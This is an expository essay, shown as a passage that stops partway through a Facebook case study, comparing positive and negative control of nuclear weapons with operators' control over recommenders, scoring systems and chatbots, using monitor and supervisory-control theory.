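# Positive and Negative Control over Algorithmic Systems

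## What positive and negative control mean, from nuclear weapons to algorithms

Positive control over a system is the ability to make it do a specified thing when someone wants it done. Negative control is the ability to keep it from doing a specified thing, or to make it stop. Everyday speech rarely separates the two because anyone in full command of a machine has both. When something breaks, a person can lose one and keep the other. For example, a driver whose accelerator has failed but whose brakes still work has negative control over the car's motion but no positive control.

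Governments have had to think hard about the distinction because commanding nuclear weapons requires both kinds of control at once, and they have quantified each. The distinction also applies to three newer kinds of system. Recommenders choose and order the posts or videos that each user of a platform sees, decision systems score people for purposes such as credit or public benefits, and chatbots reply to what users type. Companies and public bodies run these systems and can change them, but much of the systems' behaviour comes from statistical training rather than written rules. One hypothesis is that the people in charge can still block or remove what they dislike but can no longer bring about the particular behaviour they want. Testing this hypothesis requires a more exact definition of control than the everyday one, and the nuclear case provides most of that definition.

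### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and should never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the always/never dilemma. *Nuclear Surety*, a U.S. Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping the stockpile safe and under control, calls them the "always/never rule".

In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) explains what "always" and "never" each require. For "always", the weapons and the links to the people who command them must survive an enemy's first strike and still function. The threat is decapitation, an attack that leaves a country unable to order or deliver a reply. For "never", the weapons must be safe against accidents and secure against their own custodians, who might fire without permission, out of defiance or because the enemy is about to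 overrun their position.

Scott Sagan took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of how American nuclear forces avoided disaster. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage in which Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". He judged that the commands had done worse than the public knew at the time, but better than anyone had reason to expect. He attributed the failures to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence.

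Physical arrangements that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. Arceneaux points out that a state that fears decapitation can keep its weapons fully assembled, but then fewer steps separate a careless or rebellious crew from a detonation. If the state stores them in pieces, no junior commander can fire one alone, but the state needs longer to get ready when an enemy's missiles may already be on their way.

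Coded locks clearly show the conflict between positive and negative control. A permissive action link is a device in or on a weapon that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. It makes the weapon nearly useless to a thief or mutinous officer who lacks the code, but also to a loyal crew whose superiors died before they could send the code.

American presidents tried to cover that second possibility by authorising some commanders in advance. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers trace this practice of pre-delegation to an authorisation that President Eisenhower gave in May 1957. They report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his administration and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation conflicts with the use of coded locks. It is meant for when all contact with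 the political leadership has been lost, so the commander must already hold everything that a legitimate launch order needs, including the code for any lock. But a commander who holds all this can also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation favours "always" over both "never" and civilian control, which they count as a third demand.

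Suppose a weapon fires only if *n* independent locks all open. Each lock opens wrongly with probability *q* and opens rightly, when the order is genuine, with probability *r*. The chance of an unwanted firing is then *q* to the power *n*, and the chance that a wanted firing succeeds is *r* to the power *n*. As an invented example, let *q* be one in a thousand and *r* be 99%. A single lock gives one in a thousand and 99%, two locks give one in a million and about 98%, and three give one in a billion and about 97%. On these numbers, extra locks are well worth adding, because each makes an unwanted firing a thousand times less likely and lowers reliability by only about one percentage point. But this calculation assumes the locks are independent. If all the codes travel down one cable, cutting it keeps every lock shut, and the chance of a wanted firing can be no better than the chance that the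 cable survives.

States settle the dilemma differently. Scholars traditionally divide their command systems into assertive ones, in which political leaders keep close physical and administrative control of the weapons, and delegative ones, in which local custodians hold the weapons and have discretion over their use. Arceneaux objects that every state must eventually hand its weapons to the crews that deliver them. He would rather ask whether it does so in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one.

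### Measuring each side

The two demands require different measurements. The Department of Defense defines reliability as the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and users intend. Safety concerns how things fail, and it must hold whether or not a person is there to intervene.

For safety, the department limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. In normal conditions, meaning the storage, transport and wartime handling that designers expect, the limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a fire or a bullet, it is one in a million per accident or exposure. If the conventional explosive inside the warhead goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one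 in a million.

Nobody can test weapons through a billion lifetimes to confirm a figure of one in a billion, so the case for that figure has to rest largely on design. Engineers seal the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. Two independent switches, called stronglinks, control whether energy can pass through the barrier. One allows it only after a person enters a particular pattern of pulses, which nobody may store in the weapon. The other allows it only after receiving a signal that matches the weapon's expected flight. The weapon also contains weaklinks, components that a detonation requires and that are designed to fail early in a fire or a crash, before the stronglinks can give way. Weaklinks illustrate the dilemma because engineers must make them fail in a burning aircraft but survive everything the weapon should meet in ordinary service.

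A separate estimate for positive control became public through a freedom of information request by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear war plans. The instruction includes "command and control procedures reliability", the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry out every action needed to commit a weapon. This covers the period from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, during which crews must receive, decode and authenticate the order and operate the coded lock if the weapon has one. The lock helps ensure that weapons are "never" used without authorisation, but it also adds a step that can fail when they must "always" work on a valid order.

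Strategic Command keeps this number apart from the reliability of the hardware. Its planners compute the probability that a weapon arrives at its target as a product:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon system reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

The formula leaves out the chance that crews receive and act on a valid order. Hayes uses his own figures to show the effect because censors blacked out the real ones. If the weapon system works 90% of the time and crews receive and act on a valid order 85% of the time, the chance of both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, well below the 0.90 estimate based on the hardware alone. He fears that commanders will trust the system more than they should.

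He also doubts that a single number could ever describe the order chain. He draws on Ashton Carter, who argued in 1987 that connectivity under nuclear attack changes from moment to moment as aircraft move out of range, batteries run down and ground stations are lost. Peacetime exercises can't settle the matter either, because crews in a war would have to improvise, and rehearsing improvisation would undermine the strict authentication that keeps out unauthorised orders.

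The tolerances for "always" and "never" are far apart. For the radio links between airborne command posts and missile launch sites, Strategic Command treats 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. These figures are in different units from the limit of one in a million per accident, and the links are a backup, so losing one does not mean losing the order. Even so, planners have chosen to accept failures of around one in a hundred in part of the "always" system, while they demand one in a million or better for "never".

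### One phrase with opposite uses

Hayes uses "positive control" for the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used, but others in the field use the term differently. The Department of Defense wants its weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", and in its custody rules the phrase means roughly that the weapon is securely in the possession of the right people.

Strategic Air Command, which flew the American nuclear bombers of the Cold War, used the terms "positive control" and "Fail Safe" for a procedure in which crews would fly to a designated point outside enemy territory and then head home unless a "go" code reached them first. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Secretary of Defense, gives the procedure's history. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile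 in 1957, the command expected so little warning of an attack that it might have to launch its bombers before anyone had decided to use them.

Getting the bombers off the ground early served "always" because it saved them from destruction on their runways. The rule about turning back served "never". It was clever because it treated silence as an instruction to return. If the crews had set out with orders to attack unless recalled, a broken radio could have started a war. Under Fail Safe, a broken radio sent them home even if an attack had been ordered, which weakened "always".

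In a trial of positive control from November 1957 to January 1958, only 50 of 65 missions (77%) succeeded, Wainstein and colleagues record; the main problems were badly briefed crews and inadequate ground facilities. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, gives a higher figure, reporting that the "go" word had reached 95% of the mission aircraft tested. Both numbers may be right, since a mission could involve several aircraft. But the chief of staff was also arguing for a scheme he had already ordered into use for emergencies, and he promised that it would put bombers in the air without "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false.

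Under the U.S. Navy's doctrine of command by negation, silence means consent. Subordinate commanders announce what they intend to do "unless otherwise directed", then proceed if their superior doesn't object. The doctrine took shape in the 1980s, when new sensors and data links threatened to overwhelm the officer in charge of a group of ships with information. It frees the superior to watch the wider picture, but the constant reports also invite meddling. A captain's sensible local decision can still escalate a crisis. The main weakness is that superiors can veto only the actions they know about.

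Hayes's meaning of "positive control" carries over best to algorithms because it describes an ability without specifying the procedure that provides it.

### From warheads to feeds

Here, the operator is the company or public body that runs an algorithmic system and can change it. Outputs are what the system produces, such as a ranked feed, a score or a reply. Outcomes are the effects of those outputs in the world, such as a vaccination or a change of opinion. The objective is the quantity the operator has trained or set the system to predict or maximise. On a video site, this might be the probability that a user watches a clip to the end.

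An operator has positive control over a behaviour if it can take an action that reliably brings the behaviour about when wanted, and negative control if it can take an action that reliably prevents or ends it. Both definitions require a specific behaviour, such as showing a local news item among the first five posts. "Better recommendations" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the operator achieved it. Both kinds of control come in degrees. A filter that catches nine in ten spam messages gives its operator most, but not all, of the negative control it wants.

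Operators can control an algorithmic system in a few ways, which are easiest to see in a recommender. Typically the system first retrieves a candidate pool, the items from which it can build a particular user's feed, and then scores and sorts them. Suppose the pool holds 500 videos, each scored by the predicted chance that this user will finish it. The operator can remove a video, which takes it out of every pool. The operator can also demote the video, which lowers its rank without deleting it. Halving a score of 0.30, for example, puts the video below everything that scores above 0.15. Boosting raises an item above the place that the ranking model alone would give it. Doubling the same 0.30 raises the video's score to 0.60, which is still below a rival at 0.70. If the retrieval step never fetched the video for this user, there is no score to double. An operator determined to show the video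 can bypass the ranking and put it in first place by hand.

An operator can also change the system's objective. If it stops ranking videos by whether a user will finish them and starts ranking them by whether the user will call them worthwhile in a survey, it alters every feed at once without choosing what goes in any of them. It has to look at the feeds afterwards to find out what changed. Finally, the operator can turn off one feature or the whole system.

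Removal and switching off are forms of negative control, and demotion is a weaker form. Boosting is a form of positive control. A new objective can serve either purpose, and it has the widest reach and the least predictable effect of all these tools. Decision systems and chatbots have rough equivalents of them. For example, a filter can withhold a chatbot's reply, and retraining can change the objective behind all its replies.

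The always/never conflict also applies here. A chatbot filter strict enough to block every question about making poisons will also block some from parents whose child has just swallowed one. In daily operation, though, most of these systems resemble command by negation more than a missile crew waiting for a code. They act without asking, and the operator intervenes when it objects. In Arceneaux's terms, the handover took place in peacetime, for all cases at once. A naval commander also has a better chance to object in time than the operator of a recommender does, because a captain announces each intention beforehand, while a recommender builds feeds for a great many people without announcing anything. Its operator often learns about an unwanted output from people who have already seen it.

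Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can decline to use the system in a given situation, can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to understand and monitor the system well enough to notice problems, an ability without which a veto is of little use.

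These are duties to provide negative control. That includes the power to override. An official who reverses a refusal of benefits does bring about a payment, but does so by hand for one applicant, and the system will score the next applicant exactly as before. The idea of a "safe state" fits a benefits system less well than a warhead, which is safe when it does nothing. Stopping a benefits system leaves people unpaid, so its operator may hesitate to press the stop button even when it works.

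### The asymmetry claim

The asymmetry claim is that operators keep most of their negative control while they lose positive control. This seems plausible at first. An operator only needs to recognise an item to block it, but to produce a chosen pattern of behaviour, it has to find the change in data, objective or weights that yields the pattern, and a trained system has no setting that directly controls it. How far an operator could get towards a chosen result by blocking alone is a separate, formal question. The claim also implies that operators once had more positive control. The baseline could be a newspaper editor choosing the front page or a feed that lists the newest posts first, though the feed involves much less positive control.

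Nuclear history supports the claim less than the shared vocabulary suggests. In the always/never dilemma, two demands compete, and designers must give up some of one to get more of the other. That tradeoff does not imply that positive control must weaken. The tolerances for the two failures were unequal because people decided which failure was worse, and operators of algorithms make similar decisions.

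Inability therefore has to be distinguished from unwillingness. If a platform says that it wants more reliable news in its feeds and the feeds don't change, an outsider can't tell whether the platform tried everything and failed or found a setting that worked and rejected it because people spent less time on the site. Better evidence comes from inside the platform: experiments showing that a setting changed the system's behaviour, records of why managers didn't use it, or a sudden success once failure had worse consequences. Unwillingness can also become inability over time. A state that stores its warheads in pieces cannot fire one within minutes, but only because it chose to store them that way. An operator that has dismissed its editors and built everything around one objective may likewise be unable to change its system's behaviour today because of what it preferred some years ago.

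The other caution is that control over outputs is different from control over outcomes. Strategic Command's figures cover everything from the order to the damage at the target, but not whether the enemy then surrenders. By that standard, a health agency's chatbot is under positive control if it reliably gives the correct vaccination schedule when asked, even if nobody who reads the schedule gets vaccinated. Negative control has the same limit, since an operator can delete a rumour from its own platform but can't stop people repeating it at work. Comparing an operator's success at deleting posts with its failure to change minds would create a false asymmetry between negative and positive control. A fair test compares blocking an output with producing one, or preventing an outcome with bringing one about.

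## What an operator who can only block can achieve

Suppose an operator has complete negative control and no positive control. Computer scientists and control engineers have studied mechanisms in this position for decades, and political scientists have modeled a similar one, in which people can veto proposals that others write. Their results show when blocking can and can't substitute for producing.

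### Never and eventually

When several programs run at once and share data, their steps can interleave in more orders than anyone can test. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) set out a method for proving such programs correct instead, and he divided the properties to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually finishes. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

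The formal distinction between safety and liveness doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad, although textbooks usually gloss the two as "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens". Lamport's 1977 definitions use neither "bad" nor "good". "This feed never shows local news" is a safety property even if every reader would like some local news.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. For a recommender, a run could be the sequence of posts that one user sees. Their definitions then amount to this:

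- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

A breach of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone, but there is no moment at which a liveness property is definitely breached, because the required event might still happen.

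Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. Suppose the aim is "show this user local news at some point, and never show a post from a banned account". The safety part rules out runs that fail irreversibly at a definite moment, when a post from a banned account appears. The liveness part rules out runs that put off the local news forever, even though they never reach a moment when failure is final. For some aims, one of the parts is empty. "Show local news at some point" has no safety part, so an operator that can only block cannot enforce any of it.

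Safety and liveness properties also behave differently when an operator has several aims. Any number of safety properties together still make a safety property, but two liveness properties may contradict each other. For example, at any point a feed can still settle permanently into showing only news, or into showing only music, but it cannot do both. Prohibitions can accumulate until they rule out every item, but an empty feed still obeys them all.

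The distinction between safety and liveness does not match the distinction between negative and positive control, because a requirement to produce something is a safety property if it has a deadline. For example, "Show a local item among the first five posts" is a safety property because once five posts have gone by without a local item, the failure cannot be undone. Most things that an operator wants from a recommender have such a deadline, since users eventually stop scrolling. A mechanism that can only block might therefore seem able to secure them.

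### What stopping a program can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what monitors can achieve if they watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. The monitor's decision to halt a program can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later.

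His argument depends on that ignorance. Suppose a run is unacceptable now but would become acceptable if the program took some further step. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor must halt the run before it becomes unacceptable. The monitor must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. So it can enforce a policy only if every breach is final and happens at a definite step. A halting monitor can therefore enforce only policies of this kind, which are called safety properties.

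In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a shop's seller, once a customer has paid, from doing anything except delivering what the customer paid for. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. Similarly, after a user asks a recommender for local news, an operator can block everything else, but the recommender may then return nothing.

Schneider also showed that halting monitors cannot enforce every safety property. His counterexample is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program just before the limit.

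The same thing happens with the five-post rule. Suppose the first four posts aren't local and the fifth isn't either. The monitor halts the feed after the fourth. The user hasn't seen five posts without a local item, so the rule is technically satisfied, but the user is left with four posts and a blank screen. If the rule had required a local item "within a minute of opening the app", halting the feed would not have satisfied it.

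Halting lets a monitor err on the strict side, because enforcing a stricter policy than necessary also enforces the necessary one. Several monitors working together enforce all their policies at once, so an operator can add filters without weakening the earlier ones. However, a stricter policy also cuts off acceptable runs. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that permits nothing. Applied to posts, such a policy would eliminate spam but also block every legitimate post.

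An operator who can only block outputs also can't enforce some policies because they depend on what the system would have done with a different input. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, can depend on what it would have printed had the secret been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. The same problem arises with a rule that a credit score must not depend on the applicant's sex. An operator who can see and stop every score still can't tell from a woman's score what she would have received as a man. To find out, the operator has to run the system again with the applicant's sex changed.

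### What insertion adds

Halting is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares a monitor that can only halt a program with three stronger monitors: one that can also suppress single actions and let the program continue, one that can also insert actions, and one that can do both.

Their example of insertion is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger may board once and must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When somebody boards without having shown a ticket, a monitor that can only halt the ride may err whether or not it acts. If it lets the passenger stay on, the ticket may never appear. If it stops the ride, it may throw off somebody who was about to show a ticket. A monitor that can insert actions can insert the act of showing the ticket to the driver. If the passenger later shows it to the conductor as well, the rule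 is still met, because showing a ticket twice counts the same as showing it once.

That last condition limits what insertion can do for a recommender. An operator can link every post on some subject to an official source, and an unnecessary link does little harm. But an extra post at the top of a feed pushes another one down, so inserting it changes feeds that were already acceptable.

Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to produce only output that obeys the policy and to preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it. Without the second requirement, enforcement is trivial, because a monitor can ignore the program and output the same approved sequence every time. An operator can similarly turn off the ranking and send everyone one page that its staff put together by hand. It then has complete positive control over the page but no longer has a recommender.

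In general, the ability to insert actions does not let a monitor enforce more properties if it must pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next. For programs that might attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. A monitor can repair a run that is unacceptable so far only by changing it, but the run might have become acceptable a moment later without the change. The monitor can enforce more when it is allowed to delay actions or replace a sequence with an equivalent one.

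In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce some liveness properties by delaying a program's actions. One example is the policy that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor can't enforce this policy because it is a liveness property. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions holds back every action while reporting to the program that each has gone through. If the program performs the audit, the monitor releases all the actions it held back. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, which satisfies the policy because a program is allowed to do nothing.

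The monitor has enforced a liveness property here by making everything else conditional on an audit, without ever causing one. An operator could use the same method by withholding a feed until its draft contains a local item. This would work well if the recommender occasionally includes local items, but users would see an empty screen if it never does.

Holding back also has limits. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and a recommender that chooses each post by the user's reaction to the last one can't put together a whole session before showing any of it. A monitor also can't insert an action that needs a password it doesn't have, just as an operator can't show a local story that nobody has written.

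Overlapping obligations can also defeat the method. Ligatti and colleagues give the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, the program can always open a new one before closing the last, so the monitor may never reach a point where everything is closed and it can safely release the batch. A platform that wanted a correction to follow every false story would have the same problem if new false stories kept arriving before the old corrections had gone out.

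### Disabling events without forcing any

Control engineers have studied a similar limit. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* deals with systems that move from one event to the next with no fixed timing. Their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, mentions computer operating systems as an example. In this theory, a "plant" generates events spontaneously and a "supervisor" watches them. The supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but it can't disable the rest or force any event to occur. It has less power than a naval commander under command by negation, who can also give orders.

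Whether a supervisor can hold the plant to a chosen set of histories depends on one condition:

*KU* ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

*L* is the set of all finite histories the plant can generate if left alone. *K* is the set of histories the operator permits, and it includes every beginning of each of those histories. *U* is the set of events the operator can't disable, and *KU* is the set of histories made by adding one such event to a permitted history. The condition is that an event the operator can't disable must never lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one.

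Here is a small recommender. It shows a user one post, either a rumour (*r*) or a news item (*n*), and the user may then forward the post to a friend (*f*). The operator can block either post but can't stop the forwarding, which happens in a private messaging app. If ε stands for the history in which nothing has happened yet, then

*L* = {ε, *r*, *rf*, *n*, *nf*}

The operator doesn't mind people reading rumours but wants nobody to forward one, so it would permit *K* = {ε, *r*, *n*, *nf*}. This fails the condition, because *r* is in *K* and *f* can't be disabled, yet *rf* is outside *K*. Ramadge and Wonham's solution is to find the largest part of *K* that meets the condition, which here is {ε, *n*, *nf*}. The supervisor achieves it by blocking the rumour before anybody sees it. This guarantees that nobody forwards a rumour, but it also blocks rumours that the user would have read and forgotten.

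Now suppose the operator wants the user to see the news item. It blocks the rumour, and again the possible histories are {ε, *n*, *nf*}. The news item is now the only post that can appear, but ε is still possible because the plant may do nothing. The operator can't remove ε, since a permitted set has to include the beginnings of its histories and every history begins with ε. If the recommender had never retrieved the news item, *L* would be {ε, *r*, *rf*}, and blocking the rumour would leave only ε, because the supervisor can restrict what the plant does but can't add to it.

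### A veto over someone else's proposals

These formal models treat every outcome as either acceptable or unacceptable. In practice, an operator often has to decide whether to accept an improvement that falls short of what it wants. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this choice in the late 1970s for votes on public budgets. In their model, one side makes a proposal, the other can only accept or refuse it, and a refusal leaves things as they are.

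The possible states of a feed can be represented as points on a line, for example by how sensational the posts are, with the operator's ideal at 0 and the present state at 4. A new version of the recommender has an objective that would move the feed to 3. The operator can install it or keep the old one. Since 3 is closer to 0 than 4 is, the operator installs the new version and gets 1 of the 4 units of change it wanted.

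The veto did not produce even that one-unit gain, because the new version would have moved the feed to 3 even if nobody could have refused it. The veto makes a difference when the objective would move the feed to a point such as 6. The operator then refuses and the feed stays at 4, which avoids 2 units of harm but brings the feed no closer to the operator's ideal.

A proposer that knows what the operator will accept can get more of what it wants. Suppose it favours −6, on the far side of the operator's ideal, and the operator will accept anything from −4 to 4. The proposer then offers −4, the acceptable option closest to −6. This assumes that the operator accepts an offer that is exactly as bad as the alternative. A recommender doesn't bargain like this, but a company selling a scoring system to a public agency might.

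In the model, the strength of a veto also depends on what happens if the operator refuses. If refusing the new version meant switching the service off, and the operator considered that no better than a feed at 8, it would accept anything up to 8, including the proposal at 6. This is why a stop button gives a benefits agency only a weak veto.

An operator who can only block can still choose the outcome, given enough attempts, if each refusal produces a new draft. For example, if each draft takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the operator refuses any above 1, it takes four drafts on average to get an acceptable one.

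### Blocking every alternative

That possibility supports an objection to the distinction between positive and negative control. If an operator can block every alternative to A, it can produce A. "Show the news item" and "block everything except the news item" would then be two descriptions of one command, and the two kinds of control would differ only in wording.

The objection is right for some systems. A decision system that must either approve or refuse each application has two outputs, so blocking a refusal means approving. A recommender that must fill its first place from a pool of 500 videos will show the one local news video in the pool if the operator blocks the other 499. In both cases, the possible outputs already include A, the alternatives to A are few enough to block, the operator can tell A from the rest, and the system must output something. If the recommender didn't have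 to output something, it could return an empty feed, as in the supervisor's example.

A chatbot makes the first condition hard to meet. If a reply is twenty words long and each word could be any of a thousand, there are 10⁶⁰ possible replies, and nobody can list the unwanted ones. Chatbots usually write a reply in small pieces, one after another, so the operator could instead use a rule that blocks every possible next piece except the right one. The chatbot would then produce exactly the reply the operator wanted, but the operator would need to have written that reply beforehand to know what to block. This is practical for a fixed message, such as an emergency number, but it doesn't help the operator get good answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

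The need to recognise A causes problems even when the pool is small. Suppose 10 of the 500 videos are local news. The operator has a classifier, a program that sorts items into types, which flags 90% of the local news but also 5% of everything else. If the operator blocks every video the classifier doesn't flag, it keeps an average of 9 local news videos and 24.5 others, so only about 27% of what remains is local news.

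If the 10 videos are instead ones that the operator wants to remove, it can use an equally accurate classifier and block whatever is flagged. One of the 10 survives, along with about 465 other videos, so the unwanted share falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The operator also loses 24.5 harmless videos, but few users would notice. The same classifier is good at removing a rare type of item and bad at selecting it, because the items it misses are a small share of the many that remain, while those it wrongly flags outnumber the genuine ones it finds.

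The objection fails for a more basic reason when an aim has no deadline. The opposite of "local news appears at some point" is "local news never appears". The operator has no moment at which to block this opposite, because however long local news has been absent, it could still appear later. Alpern and Schneider point out that the opposite of a safety property need not be a safety property, so a command to produce something can't always be replaced by a command to block its opposite.

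### Rarity and the cost of a command

If rarity causes much of the difficulty, its effect should be separable from that of the command's direction. One way to separate them is to measure how far a command pushes the system from its ordinary behaviour.

Let *p* be the probability that an ordinary output is one the operator would keep. Blocking the rest and drawing again until something acceptable comes up multiplies the probability of each acceptable output by 1/*p* and reduces that of the others to zero. A standard measure of the distance between the new behaviour and the old, called relative entropy, takes the average of the base-2 logarithm of those multipliers. All the surviving outputs have the same multiplier, so the average is simply

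cost = log₂(1/*p*) = −log₂ *p*

Blocking half of a system's outputs changes its output distribution by 1 bit, and blocking three quarters changes it by 2 bits. No other way of confining the system to acceptable outputs changes the distribution less by this measure.

| Command | Outputs kept | Cost in bits | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time | 98% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
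| Produce a behaviour that occurs 98% of the time | 98% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Block a behaviour that occurs 98% of the time | 2% | 5.64 | 50 |
| Produce a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time | 2% | 5.64 | 50 |

By this measure, the amount of filtering required depends only on how rare the acceptable outputs are, not on whether the operator wants to block a behaviour or produce it. Blocking the 2% behaviour takes almost no filtering and producing it takes a lot, which seems to support the asymmetry claim. But blocking a 98% behaviour takes exactly as much filtering as producing a 2% one, because the operator keeps the same outputs in both cases.

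This suggests why the asymmetry claim seems plausible. Operators don't order a system to do what it already does 98% of the time, so their positive commands are mostly for rare behaviour. Many of the things they block, such as spam or graphic violence, are also rare. They may therefore be comparing how easy it is to block something rare with how hard it is to produce something rare, and attributing the difference to whether the command is negative or positive. An operator that tried to remove sensational posts from a feed where they made up 98% of the content would find negative control much harder.

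The number of bits needed also depends on exactly what the operator asks for. Take a feed of ten posts, each with an independent 2% chance of being local news. Keeping local news out of the whole feed takes 0.29 bits. A request for "more local news" could mean getting it into at least one of the ten places, which takes 2.45 bits, into one particular place, which takes 5.64 bits, or into all ten, which takes 56 bits.

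The direction of the command still matters, because the calculation assumes that the system keeps drawing until it has something acceptable to show. If the system can show nothing instead, an operator can block a 98% behaviour without searching for an alternative, whereas showing nothing never fulfils a request. The size of this advantage depends on whether the operator can accept an empty result. A chatbot can decline to answer a question about poisons, but a video site can't go long without showing videos.

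### Systems that change in response

All these models assume that the system doesn't change while the operator blocks. The supervisor faces a fixed set of possible histories, and the number of bits that blocking requires is calculated from probabilities measured beforehand. But most real recommenders keep learning from how users respond to the posts they see, and the people who write the posts learn too.

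Even before any learning takes place, blocking a post in a ranked feed moves the next-highest item up, and an objective that favoured one rumour is likely to favour another version of it. The calculation in bits instead assumes that the acceptable outputs keep their relative frequencies. Learning can then undo a block that worked at first. If an operator bans headlines with a particular teasing phrase while its objective still rewards clicks, writers have a reason to find a new phrase, and the recommender will promote whatever they find. Schneider warned that even in a program that does not change, a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor knows every way the program can send one, and some of those ways may lie deep inside it. When the system and its users adapt, they keep adding new ways for the monitor to track.

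Adaptation can also help the operator. If engineers retrain a system on the outputs that a filter let through, acceptable outputs become more common and the filter has fewer to block in the next round. Strictly speaking, an operator that retrains its system is doing more than blocking, but only its rejections guide the retraining.

How well this works depends on the filter. In the example above, 27% of the videos the classifier passed were local news, and the rest were lookalikes it passed by mistake. A system that learned to imitate the passed videos perfectly would produce local news 27% of the time instead of 2%. A second round would help only if the classifier then blocked some of the kinds of lookalike it had passed in the first. If it always passed the same kinds, the share of local news would stay at 27%.

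## Facebook's ranking change of 2018 and its vaccine campaign of 2021

In 2018 Facebook gave a new objective to its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the app. In 2021 it used the same feed to promote Covid-19 vaccines. Both efforts had results the company did not want. Outsiders can compare what Facebook was unable to do with what it declined to do, because journalists later published much of what employees wrote about their experiments' findings and the changes managers turned down. This comparison helps show whether the unwanted results are good evidence that operators have lost positive control, as they appear to be.

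The evidence is partial. WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press story, traces one set of documents to Frances Haugen, a former employee. She disclosed them to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, and a group of news organisations obtained those copies. Employees whose job was to find harmful content wrote many of the memos, often to argue for a particular fix, and reporters chose which memos to write about. A leaked memo is decent evidence of what a test found or what a manager refused, but weaker evidence of how common a problem was or why the company as a whole acted as it did.

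### Points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The ranking already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would now also favour posts likely to start conversations. Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was for users' well-being, because research suggested that talking to each other did people more good than passively watching videos. He warned that users would spend less time on Facebook. At the end of the month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut that time by roughly 5%.

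In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, the teams that studied the decline never found its cause.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

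Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that the ranking algorithm had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017, and that Facebook cut this to four in 2018. This differs slightly from Hagey and Horwitz's account, perhaps because theirs describes the points Facebook used to judge the change's success rather than the ranking itself. In both accounts, a comment could be worth up to 30 likes.

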